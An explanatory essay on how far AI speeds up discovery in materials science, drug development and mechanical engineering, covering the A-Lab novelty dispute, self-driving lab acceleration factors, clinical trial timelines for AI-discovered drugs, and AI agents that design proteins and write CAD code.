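In November 2023 Google DeepMind published the predictions of GNoME, an AI system that proposes crystals and estimates whether they would be stable. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, about eleven times the number of entries in the main database of known ones. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements has lower energy. Knowing that a crystal is stable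 isn't enough for a chemist to work out which ingredients or temperatures will produce it. According to the review *From prediction to realization*, laboratories had made only several hundred of the millions of structures at publication.

Language models now face the same obstacle. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked chips. All seven found new candidates by calculation, and the best model averaged four per run. But only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Better simulation tools will mostly produce more predictions. For example, Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex simulation method from start to finish.

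The A-Lab at Berkeley was an attempt to make predicted compounds as fast as computers could suggest them. Its robots mixed and heated powders and took an X-ray diffraction pattern of each product. A crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks that helps identify it, and software compared these peaks with those expected from the target. If a synthesis failed, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

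Leeman and colleagues reanalysed those 41 and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In some cases the software's match to the X-ray pattern was very poor, and in others a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better. The most common problem was disorder. In a crystal that combines sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms can share the same positions at random. GNoME and similar systems usually give each element its own positions, so an ordered version of a known disordered material looks like a new compound. They judged that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known disordered materials, and noticed the same problem in the small part of GNoME's list that they examined.

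Szymanski and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

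Both sides therefore agree that the A-Lab did not show it had discovered 41 materials. They still disagree about how many of its target compounds it made. X-ray patterns alone may not settle this, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have nearly identical peaks. Even if the A-Lab team's count is right, the result is evidence about the speed of synthesis, roughly two compounds a day, and provides little evidence about discovery.

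Periodic Labs, a California start-up, is working on the A-Lab's weakest step, the interpretation of X-ray diffraction patterns. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab paper, founded it with Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model trained for this task on data from its own laboratory. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. A model that interprets patterns better should catch poor matches and overlooked mixtures. It can't recover information that the pattern doesn't contain, so detecting disorder will sometimes require other measurements.

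Fedus argues that published data are poor for training such models because papers omit synthesis details and rarely report failures. Fedus also said that soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists could not keep up with the data. Faster analysis would therefore shorten some laboratory work, at least until the furnaces again limit the pace.

### How a self-driving lab chooses its next experiment

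In a self-driving lab, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, identify Bayesian optimisation as the most widely used method of choosing. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every recipe that the laboratory hasn't tried, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. A rule called an acquisition function combines the two numbers into a score, and the laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score. One common rule is

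> score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much the laboratory values exploration, meaning the testing of recipes it knows little about. If κ is zero, it only exploits what it knows and always picks the recipe with the best prediction.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the heating temperature that gives an electrolyte the highest conductivity. Heating at 350 °C gave 0.30 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), and heating at 450 °C gave 0.55 mS/cm. The table shows made-up predictions for three other temperatures, with κ set to 1.

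| Temperature | Prediction | Score | Prediction after testing 650 °C | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 °C | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 525 °C | 0.55 ± 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 650 °C | 0.40 ± 0.40 | 0.80 | Measured: 0.10 | – |

A laboratory that always tested the temperature with the best predicted result would choose 475 °C. With κ at 1, it tries 650 °C first, because the model's predictions at high temperatures are so uncertain that the result might be excellent. The result is poor, which makes 525 °C look less promising too, and the laboratory tries 475 °C next. The 650 °C test adds one experiment and rules out a large range of temperatures.

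Lee and colleagues point out that a purely statistical search, which includes no chemistry, can propose alloys that nobody could make. Researchers therefore increasingly build physical rules into the model or add a language model to the search loop.

Fei and colleagues did the latter in the A-Lab's successor, using agents based on GPT-5. One agent looked for samples with surprising results, proposed explanations and designed experiments to test them. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to untried combinations of metals. After 289 samples, a Bayesian optimiser began giving the pattern-finding agent 40 candidates at a time to choose from. People still sealed each sample by hand before its X-ray measurement.

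The share of samples that were both fairly pure and reasonably conductive rose from 1.33% (one sample) in the first 75 that the agents proposed to 5.33% (four samples) in the last 75. If the agents had learned nothing, at least four of the five successes would still have come in the last 75 about 18% of the time. The campaign is better evidence that agents can run a long search than that they improve during it. The conductivity threshold was also low, at 0.05 mS/cm, whereas developers of solid-state batteries usually want about 1 mS/cm.

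*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller campaign that aimed to explain film growth as well as produce a good sample. Agents grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, and deliberately tried conditions that they expected to fail, to test their own hypotheses. In 18 experiments they found that good films grow between 650 and 690 °C and that crystallisation starts abruptly at a threshold temperature. Other researchers can check these findings in their own equipment, which makes them more useful for later scale-up than a single optimised sample.

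### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers compare a self-driving lab with some other way of choosing experiments. The acceleration factor (AF) counts how many experiments each approach needs to reach the same target, and the enhancement factor (EF) compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac{\text{reference experiments needed to reach the target}}{\text{AI-chosen experiments needed to reach it}}$$

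$$\mathrm{EF}=\frac{\text{best result after } n \text{ AI-chosen experiments}}{\text{best result after } n \text{ reference experiments}}$$

If random choice needs 60 experiments to find an electrolyte with a conductivity of 1 mS/cm and an algorithm needs ten, the acceleration factor (AF) is 6. If the best conductivity after 20 experiments is 0.9 mS/cm with the algorithm and 0.6 mS/cm with random choice, the enhancement factor (EF) is 1.5.

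*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected these acceleration factors from the literature. Only 40% of the 111 papers it covers on self-driving labs included any such comparison. The 33 factors it lists range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6 and the middle half between 3 and 18.

Adesiji and colleagues observe that AF tends to rise with the number of variables in the recipe. More variables mean many more combinations, so random choice wastes more experiments. Grouping their 33 values shows that the trend is uneven.

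| Variables in the recipe | Comparisons | Median AF | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.3–25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4–100 |
| 5–7 | 9 | 5 | 2–61 |
| 8–10 | 4 | 11.5 | 5–37.5 |

A forecaster can reasonably expect an algorithm to help little when it tunes one temperature and more when it balances several ingredients. Beyond that, the number of variables is a weak guide to how much it will help.

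The enhancement factor (EF) usually lies between 1 and 2 when it measures the property itself. It peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines, because random selection eventually finds good recipes too. Some papers use the same name for the number of good recipes found, which gives values as high as 23.

Nineteen of the 33 acceleration factors compare the algorithm with random choice. This overstates its advantage over chemists, who start near recipes that worked before. If an experienced chemist would need a third as many experiments as random choice, an acceleration factor of 6 falls to 2 when measured against the chemist.

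The list includes only two direct comparisons with people. In one, a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, an AF of about 1.3. In the other, on battery electrolytes, random choice outperformed a person, with an AF of 1.3.

The review also describes a larger contest, on a chemical reaction with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the optimiser in the first five experiments. The optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it had found the best recipe, which none of the chemists found. Chemists may therefore reach a good recipe sooner, but the optimiser is far better at finding the best one.

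The choice of target can change AF greatly, even with the same data. In one campaign to find tough 3D-printed structures, AF was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of evenly spaced designs, and 56 when it was the algorithm's own best result. The experiment counts also tend to leave out those researchers run beforehand to decide which ranges of temperature or composition to search.

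### From fewer experiments to fewer days

AF compares numbers of experiments, so it doesn't measure the speed-up in elapsed time. Suppose random choice needs 180 samples and an algorithm needs 30, an AF of 6. The Berkeley furnaces hold 12 samples and take 21 hours. A chemist who fills them every time finishes 180 random samples in 15 rounds, or 13 days. If the algorithm runs its 30 experiments one after another to learn from each, it takes 26 days. To finish sooner than the chemist, it has to choose whole batches. It then can't use the result of one sample to choose another in the same batch, so it will probably need more than 30.

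The other way to save time is to collect more data per hour. North Carolina State University's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* describes the university's 2025 result with flow reactors, in which chemicals react while moving along a narrow channel. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to finish, which could take an hour. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second. In tests on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), it collected at least ten times as much data in the same time and identified the best candidates on its first try after training.

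Ten times as many readings are less informative than ten times as many experiments, because readings taken half a second apart come from nearly the same mixture. The method also works only for reactions that run in a liquid and that a sensor can track. A 2026 project at NC State extends the approach to crystals with several elements, but the approach doesn't help with a powder that has to spend 21 hours in a furnace.

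Faster measurement has the same limit. *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* (Squires, 2026) reports that the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, cut one kind of optical measurement from 60–90 minutes to 0.1–0.3 seconds. The laboratory calls this a roughly thousandfold reduction, though its own figures imply at least 12,000. If the Berkeley robots had been making a 75-minute measurement on each sample, removing it would cut the time one sample takes from start to finish from 23.5 hours to 22.3, a speed-up of about 1.06 times. Faster measurement would matter much more for the nanocrystals and semiconductor films that the Rockies laboratory studies. People there still choose the settings and evaluate the finished catalysts.

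### What ten times fewer experiments does to the whole cycle

On SES AI's timetable, the whole path takes nine to 14 years, five of them in the laboratory. An algorithm could avoid some of the laboratory experiments, but researchers also have to design cells, build equipment and wait for ageing tests. The table assumes that avoidable experiments take three of the five years and that the time they take falls in proportion to their number.

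| Change in the laboratory | Laboratory years | Whole path, years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9–14 | 1 |
| 1.3 times fewer experiments | 4.3 | 8.3–13.3 | 1.05–1.08 |
| 6 times fewer | 2.5 | 6.5–11.5 | 1.2–1.4 |
| 10 times fewer | 2.3 | 6.3–11.3 | 1.2–1.4 |
| No avoidable experiments at all | 2 | 6–11 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Laboratory research instant | 0 | 4–9 | 1.6–2.3 |

A tenfold saving in experiments makes the battery material arrive 1.2 to 1.4 times sooner. A sixfold saving would give nearly the same speedup, but a 1.3-fold saving, which was the margin over experts in the temperature search, would give a much smaller one.

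The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium says in *Self-driving labs* that such labs can cut the time to bring a material to market from an average of 20 years to as little as one. To do that, the labs would have to shorten stages that now take at least 95% of the time, and scale-up and qualification together would have to fit within the remaining year. But in SES AI's timetable, laboratory research takes only 36% to 56% of the time. The withdrawn MIT paper had seemed to show AI-assisted discoveries quickly becoming products, and without it there is little direct evidence that the later stages are getting faster.

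Scale-up is slow partly because a recipe that works in a small crucible may fail in a large furnace. Heat reaches the middle of a big batch more slowly, and cheaper ingredients bring more impurities. Engineers often discover the problem only after they have bought equipment and made kilograms of the material. A new project at the Rockies laboratory addresses the start of scale-up. It aims to develop catalysts ten times faster by making thousands of samples a day, and to produce the resulting catalysts by the kilogram.

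Self-driving labs could help the later stages more by supplying better candidates, and more of them. The timetable assumes that the first material to leave the laboratory succeeds. Suppose instead that each candidate has a one-in-three chance of surviving the small-cell stage, and that the stage takes two years. A company that tries one candidate at a time will need three rounds on average, or six years. If its laboratory can supply three candidates at once, each round has about a 70% chance of producing at least one survivor, and the average wait falls to 2.8 years. That saves a little over three years, more than the 2.7 years saved by running ten times fewer experiments.

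The company would pay for three sets of trials, and the candidates would have to be different enough that they don't all fail for the same reason. Three variants of one lithium halide, for example, might all react with moisture in the factory air. A laboratory can guard against that by searching several families of compounds and by having its software also optimise for cost and stability in air from the start.

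## Drug candidates: discovery and clinical trials

Drug developers can't tell whether a molecule helps patients until they give it to patients, whereas a battery maker can learn most of what matters about a new electrolyte by testing it in battery cells. More than nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so the industry runs many slow trials for every approved drug.

### From target to approval

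A drug's target is usually a protein that researchers think drives a disease, and the candidate is the molecule they choose to act on it. After safety tests in animals, phase 1 trials check the candidate's safety and find a tolerable dose in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test whether it helps patients. Phase 3 trials try to confirm the benefit in larger groups, against a placebo or an existing drug. A regulator, such as the FDA in the United States, then reviews the results.

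The table combines two sets of industry averages. The figures for the stages before trials come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010). The rest come from the trade association BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), which covers nearly 10,000 drug programmes. BIO's times include the gaps between phases.

| Stage | Average years | Share that moves on |
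|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4.5 | 51% |
| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |
| **Whole path** | **16.0** | **7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1** |

Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters in people.

The total of 16 years is a rough baseline, because other estimates differ somewhat and the figures for the stages before trials are more than 15 years old. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found median lengths of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for individual phase 1, 2 and 3 trials. Their estimate of overall success, 13.8%, differs partly because they filled in phases that were missing from the records.

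### How much AI shortened one discovery

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that builds AI for drug discovery, used its software to rank possible targets. TNIK, an enzyme that few researchers had linked to the disease, ranked at the top of its class, and the software then generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes molecules shaped to form a chemical bond at one point on the enzyme and fill a deep pocket beside it.

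*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to a drug candidate. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the typical time at three to five years, so this stage went two to three times faster. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company's record times are 9 to 18 months.

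The gain is probably smaller for drug projects in general. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* notes that the 18 months, and a reported cost of about $150,000, are the industry's own figures. Rentosertib is also a showcase project, while the baseline describes ordinary ones. Chemists had already made TNIK inhibitors for cancer research, so the software had known molecules to learn from. For forecasting, a twofold speed-up is a safer assumption than a threefold one.

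### Protein design and why binding is an early step

Many newer drugs are proteins, such as antibodies that attach to a target and block it. To design one, software proposes a shape that fits the target's surface and then a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small proteins designed for five targets. Thirty-five (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of those bound to the inflammatory signal IL-17A, and only one bound to TrkA. OpenAI still used specialised structure-prediction software to choose which designs to test.

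Anthropic's agents had a higher hit rate with more specialised help. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Claude models a 16,000-word protocol and a budget for cloud computing. The models chose where on each target to bind, installed open-source protein-design programs, ran them for 24 to 48 hours, and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.

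eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* puts the usual hit rate in industry at 10% to 15%. The three rates aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others. OpenAI's result is notable mainly because its models reached a normal rate without specialised design software.

A higher hit rate saves little time. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a batch of 30 has a 97% chance of containing at least one binder, and the laboratory tests the whole batch at once. The higher rate matters more for difficult targets, where a whole batch may fail.

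A useful drug must do more than bind its target. It must avoid binding similar proteins, survive in the body, and change what the target does. It must also be safe, which for a newly invented protein includes not provoking the immune system. Animal studies are informative only if the drug also binds the animal's version of the target. Shanehsazzadeh tested 233 of the binders on the mouse version, and 130 bound it. But nobody determined the structure of any design experimentally, so the places where they attach are still predictions.

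Finding the first molecules that act on a target takes about one year on average, according to Paul and colleagues. If AI made that step instant, the 16-year path would become 15 years, a 1.07x speed-up.

### The most advanced AI-discovered drugs

Rentosertib has gone furthest among drugs for which AI chose the target and generated the molecule. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, a team at Peking Union Medical College Hospital led a phase 2a trial in 71 patients at 22 centres. The patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to Respiratory Therapy, forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

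With about 18 patients per group, that difference could be partly luck. In the published results, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the 95% confidence intervals for that dose (11 to 186 mL) and placebo (−116 to 76 mL) overlap. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, PUMCH's own account, reports diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients. These ended when patients stopped taking the drug, but people with IPF would have to take it for years.

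Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company calls it the first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug.

The word "generative" matters because zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that many lists count as AI-discovered, has already finished phase 3 trials. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, whose software simulates the physics of a molecule attaching to its target. Machine learning helped extend those calculations to more molecules. The Japanese company Takeda then bought the drug.

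Bristol Myers Squibb already sold Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), a pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2, so software didn't have to find the target. The aim was a molecule that blocked TYK2 better. In a trial comparing the two pills, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on Sotyktu. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it blocks an inflammatory signal. Both depend on the molecule's design, so the software may have contributed to the better result.

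The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026), almost five years after Sotyktu launched in 2022. Although zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can improve a drug, it is therefore little evidence that computation can deliver one sooner.

Recursion's REC-994 was less successful. Machine-learning software compared images of diseased and healthy cells and picked out a compound that made the diseased cells look healthier. The compound appeared safe in a phase 2 trial of 62 patients with a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, and early scans were encouraging. Longer follow-up did not confirm a benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

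### Success rates by phase

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted clinical trial results up to the end of 2023 for drugs from companies that specialise in AI (*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*). The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Rate | 95% interval | BIO's industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
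| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29% |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that people tolerate. Some of the gap may come from different counting, because BIO records a failure whenever a drug doesn't go on to phase 2, even if the company only ran out of money.

The phase 2 sample is so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from below the industry average to more than twice that average. About 20 completed phase 2 programmes would usually be enough to detect a doubling, so phase 2 results are worth watching closely over the next few years. In phase 3, the only success is zasocitinib, and whether it counts depends on the definition of AI.

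### Why trials take so long

Zhavoronkov says that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives Insilico's planned dates, which show how the time in phase 3 is spent.

| Step | Planned dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Follow the last patient for a year and analyse the results | To December 2029 | 13 |
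| Prepare the application | To March 2030 | 3 |
| FDA review | To September 2030 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **48** |

Enrolment takes the longest. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each has to find a suitable patient about every four months. The patients must be over 40, have a confirmed diagnosis and reduced lung volume, and accept that they may get a placebo for a year. IPF is uncommon, and other trials recruit from the same patients.

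The year of follow-up is needed because the disease progresses slowly relative to measurement error. Patients on placebo in phase 2a lost 20 mL in 12 weeks, but two readings from one patient on the same day can differ by up to 150 mL and still count as consistent. At that rate, patients would lose about 90 mL over a year, while the measurement error would stay the same.

Dosing adds time in the earlier phases. In a typical phase 1 trial, doctors give a low dose to a small group, wait to see if side effects appear, and then give a higher dose to the next group. They also have to test repeated doses, because a drug can build up in the body over days or weeks.

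The number of patients depends on how well the drug works. For a trial with two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is about

$$n \approx 21\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the average difference that the drug makes and σ is the spread of results among patients. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. If rentosertib's trial needed only 80 patients and enrolled them at the same rate, enrolment would take 6.5 months instead of 26, and the whole phase 3 programme would take 28.5 months instead of 48.

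Safety testing sets a separate minimum number of patients. A side effect seen in none of 160 treated patients could still affect about one patient in 50, or one in 13 if only 40 were treated. That is why Takeda needed nearly 3,000 patients in phase 3 even though zasocitinib has a large effect. On Stein Gold's percentages, about 72 patients per group would have been enough to show that zasocitinib clears skin better than Sotyktu. For drugs meant for long-term use in diseases that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval.

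### What AI and regulators have shortened

AI helps most with paperwork and the search for patients. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024), Jin, Wang and colleagues found that clinicians using their system spent 43% less time checking whether patients qualified for trials. This saves working time but doesn't increase the number of patients with IPF near the 50 hospitals. It could still shorten enrolment if hospitals now overlook many patients who qualify.

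AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each new patient would do on placebo, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation in the results. If the predictions have a correlation r with the actual outcomes, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many patients. At r = 0.5, that is a quarter fewer, which would cut rentosertib's enrolment from 26 months to about 20. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022.

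Regulators have concentrated on the stages they control. Since December 2022, US law has not required animal tests before a trial, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many of these tests for antibodies. The FDA aims to finish priority reviews in six months, compared with ten for standard reviews, and rentosertib's planned dates are based on the six-month target. In June 2025 the FDA began offering a few companies a voucher for reviews in one to two months. China has cut the time it takes to approve the start of some trials from 60 working days to 30.

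These changes help, but they affect the shorter stages. If every review took two months instead of 1.3 years, the 16-year path would shrink by a little over a year, a speed-up of about 1.08 times. Enrolment and follow-up, which take up most of the later phases, have changed much less.

### Two changes on one timeline

Faster discovery and better prediction would have very different effects. The table applies both to the 16-year path, assuming 100 drugs enter phase 1 each year.

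| Change | Years from target to approval | Speed-up | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 1 | 7.9 |
| Discovery takes 18 months | 13.0 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Discovery is instant | 11.5 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 58% | 16.0 | 1 | 15.7 |
| Instant discovery and doubled success | 11.5 | 1.4 | 15.7 |

If discovery were instant, each new drug would arrive 4.5 years earlier, but the number of approvals per year would not rise, apart from a one-time surge as projects already under way finished early. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double approvals, even though each successful drug would take just as long to develop.

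Companies could use faster discovery to send more drugs into trials. If 200 drugs a year entered phase 1, approvals would also double, but companies would have to run 104 phase 2 programmes a year instead of 52. Better prediction would double approvals with the original 52. In both cases, phase 3 programmes, which are usually the most expensive, would rise from 15 to 30 a year.

The table also understates the benefit of better prediction for patients waiting for a first treatment. Suppose one company works on a disease and tests one drug at a time in phase 2. At 3.6 years per attempt, the average wait for a drug that passes is 12.5 years with a 29% success rate and 6.2 years with 58%. Doubling the success rate therefore saves more time than instant discovery would. The saving is smaller where several companies test drugs at once, or where trials of poor drugs stop early.

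### Will biology move ten times faster?

Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. If progress means approved drugs, the time needed for approval is a serious problem for this forecast. On the timeline above, a drug takes 11.5 years to reach approval even if discovery is instant. If trials don't change, no drug whose target AI chose during those 10 years would be approved within them.

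Amodei expects trials to get shorter. His essay argues that trials are slow in large part because they evaluate drugs that barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can move much faster. The formula for trial size and the COVID-19 vaccines both support this. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in the US in 11 months. But governments and companies spent heavily to overlap the phases, researchers had worked on the technology for decades, and the virus was spreading so fast that 170 infections, enough to show that the vaccine worked, accumulated within months. A trial in IPF can't produce results that quickly, however good the drug.

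Blekhman is more sceptical, arguing in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that physical, institutional and human steps set the pace of biomedical research, such as breeding mice, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. One example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI-driven drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform, and much of the speed came from having its own animal facility, with protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

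Capable's laboratory addresses the waiting that Blekhman describes, but a result in mice may still be wrong about people. Many drug researchers see this as the main limit. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, compare the value of testing more candidates with the value of a laboratory model that predicts patients' results better. A simple version of their argument assumes that a company tests N candidates in a laboratory model and takes the best one into trials. If ρ is the correlation between the laboratory result and the true benefit to patients, the expected benefit of the chosen drug is

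> expected benefit = ρ × (average best score among N random candidates)

The table gives the result in standard deviations above an average candidate, assuming that scores and benefits follow normal distributions.

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.31 |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates helps about as much as raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.6, so AI that only generates more molecules, or tests them faster in the same cells, runs into diminishing returns. It can also make the disease model worse if researchers choose cells for convenience. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for an eye disease that causes blindness. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's article, Robin proposed testing with cells taken directly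 from the eye, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was faster and easier to get.

AI could also improve ρ, which is the best argument for Amodei's view. Human genetics already provides one reliable way to choose better targets. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times more likely to get from phase 1 to launch if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease, as it links TYK2 to psoriasis. For diseases without clear genetic clues, AI might find similar evidence in patients' records, tissue samples and past trials, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so reliably enough to raise success in phase 2.

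Without more trials, better prediction could raise the number of drugs approved per year by at most a factor of 12.7, even if every drug that entered phase 1 were approved. A tenfold rise would require 79 of every 100 to succeed, compared with about eight now. Running more trials would lower that requirement, but companies would need many more patients, hospitals and doctors.

Elapsed time is harder still to cut tenfold, because 16 years would have to become 19 months, and rentosertib's phase 3 trial follows each patient for a year. An optimistic path might take six months each for discovery, animal tests and review, 18 months for phase 1, two years for phase 2 and three years for phase 3. That adds up to eight years, half of the 16. If phase 2 success also doubled and companies started up to twice as many trials, approvals per year would be two to four times as high. That would be extraordinary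 for medicine, but well short of tenfold. The increase would also take most of a decade to appear, because the first drugs to benefit fully would still have to go through every phase.

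## Mechanical parts: geometry, simulation, prototypes and certification

An engineer can often make a new metal part and test it to failure within weeks of designing it, whereas a drug developer may wait years to learn whether a molecule works. The engineering cycle gets much longer when many parts have to work together, as in a car or a rocket engine, and longer still when a regulator has to approve the result.

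### From a bracket to a rocket engine

A simple bracket can go from requirements to prototype in days or weeks, although GE's bracket took almost ten months to reach approved production. Engineers draw the shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A simulation program then splits it into thousands of small blocks and calculates how far each one stretches, which shows where the part would bend or crack.

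In an assembly, a change to one part can invalidate the design of another. A rocket engine uses propellant more efficiently when the gas in its thrust chamber is hotter, but the walls then need more cooling, which changes the channels inside them and the stresses in the metal. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tracks these dependencies. In the paper's example, the agent found no cooling layout that met the limits. After engineers approved a new operating point, it redid the affected calculations, generated the geometry, and coordinated simulations of the flow, combustion and structure. The example covers a small engine and stops at simulation.

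An engine test campaign takes far longer than the firings themselves. The Exploration Company (2026) started developing its Huracan lunar-lander engine in 2022 and was firing the whole system by early 2026. It completed 26 firings in seven weeks, but the engine burned for just over six minutes in total. Certification adds more firings, even for a proven design. NASA scheduled 12 for newly built RS-25 engines, the type that powered the Space Shuttle. A full-length run lasts about 500 seconds, as long as the engine has to burn during a launch.

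### How language models write CAD

Language models usually design parts by writing code. In parametric CAD, a short program builds a shape from operations and dimensions. These lines, for the open-source library CadQuery, make a round plate with six bolt holes:

```python
plate = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .circle(50).extrude(10)      # disc, 50 mm radius, 10 mm thick
    .faces(">Z").workplane()     # work on the top face
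    .polarArray(35, 0, 360, 6)   # six points on a 35 mm circle
    .hole(9))                    # a 9 mm hole at each point
```

Changing 35 to 40 in the code moves all six holes outward and changes nothing else. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) prefer code to AI models that generate a 3D shape directly, because the same code always gives the same part and software can measure the result exactly. When the code fails, the agent can often learn what to fix from the error message.

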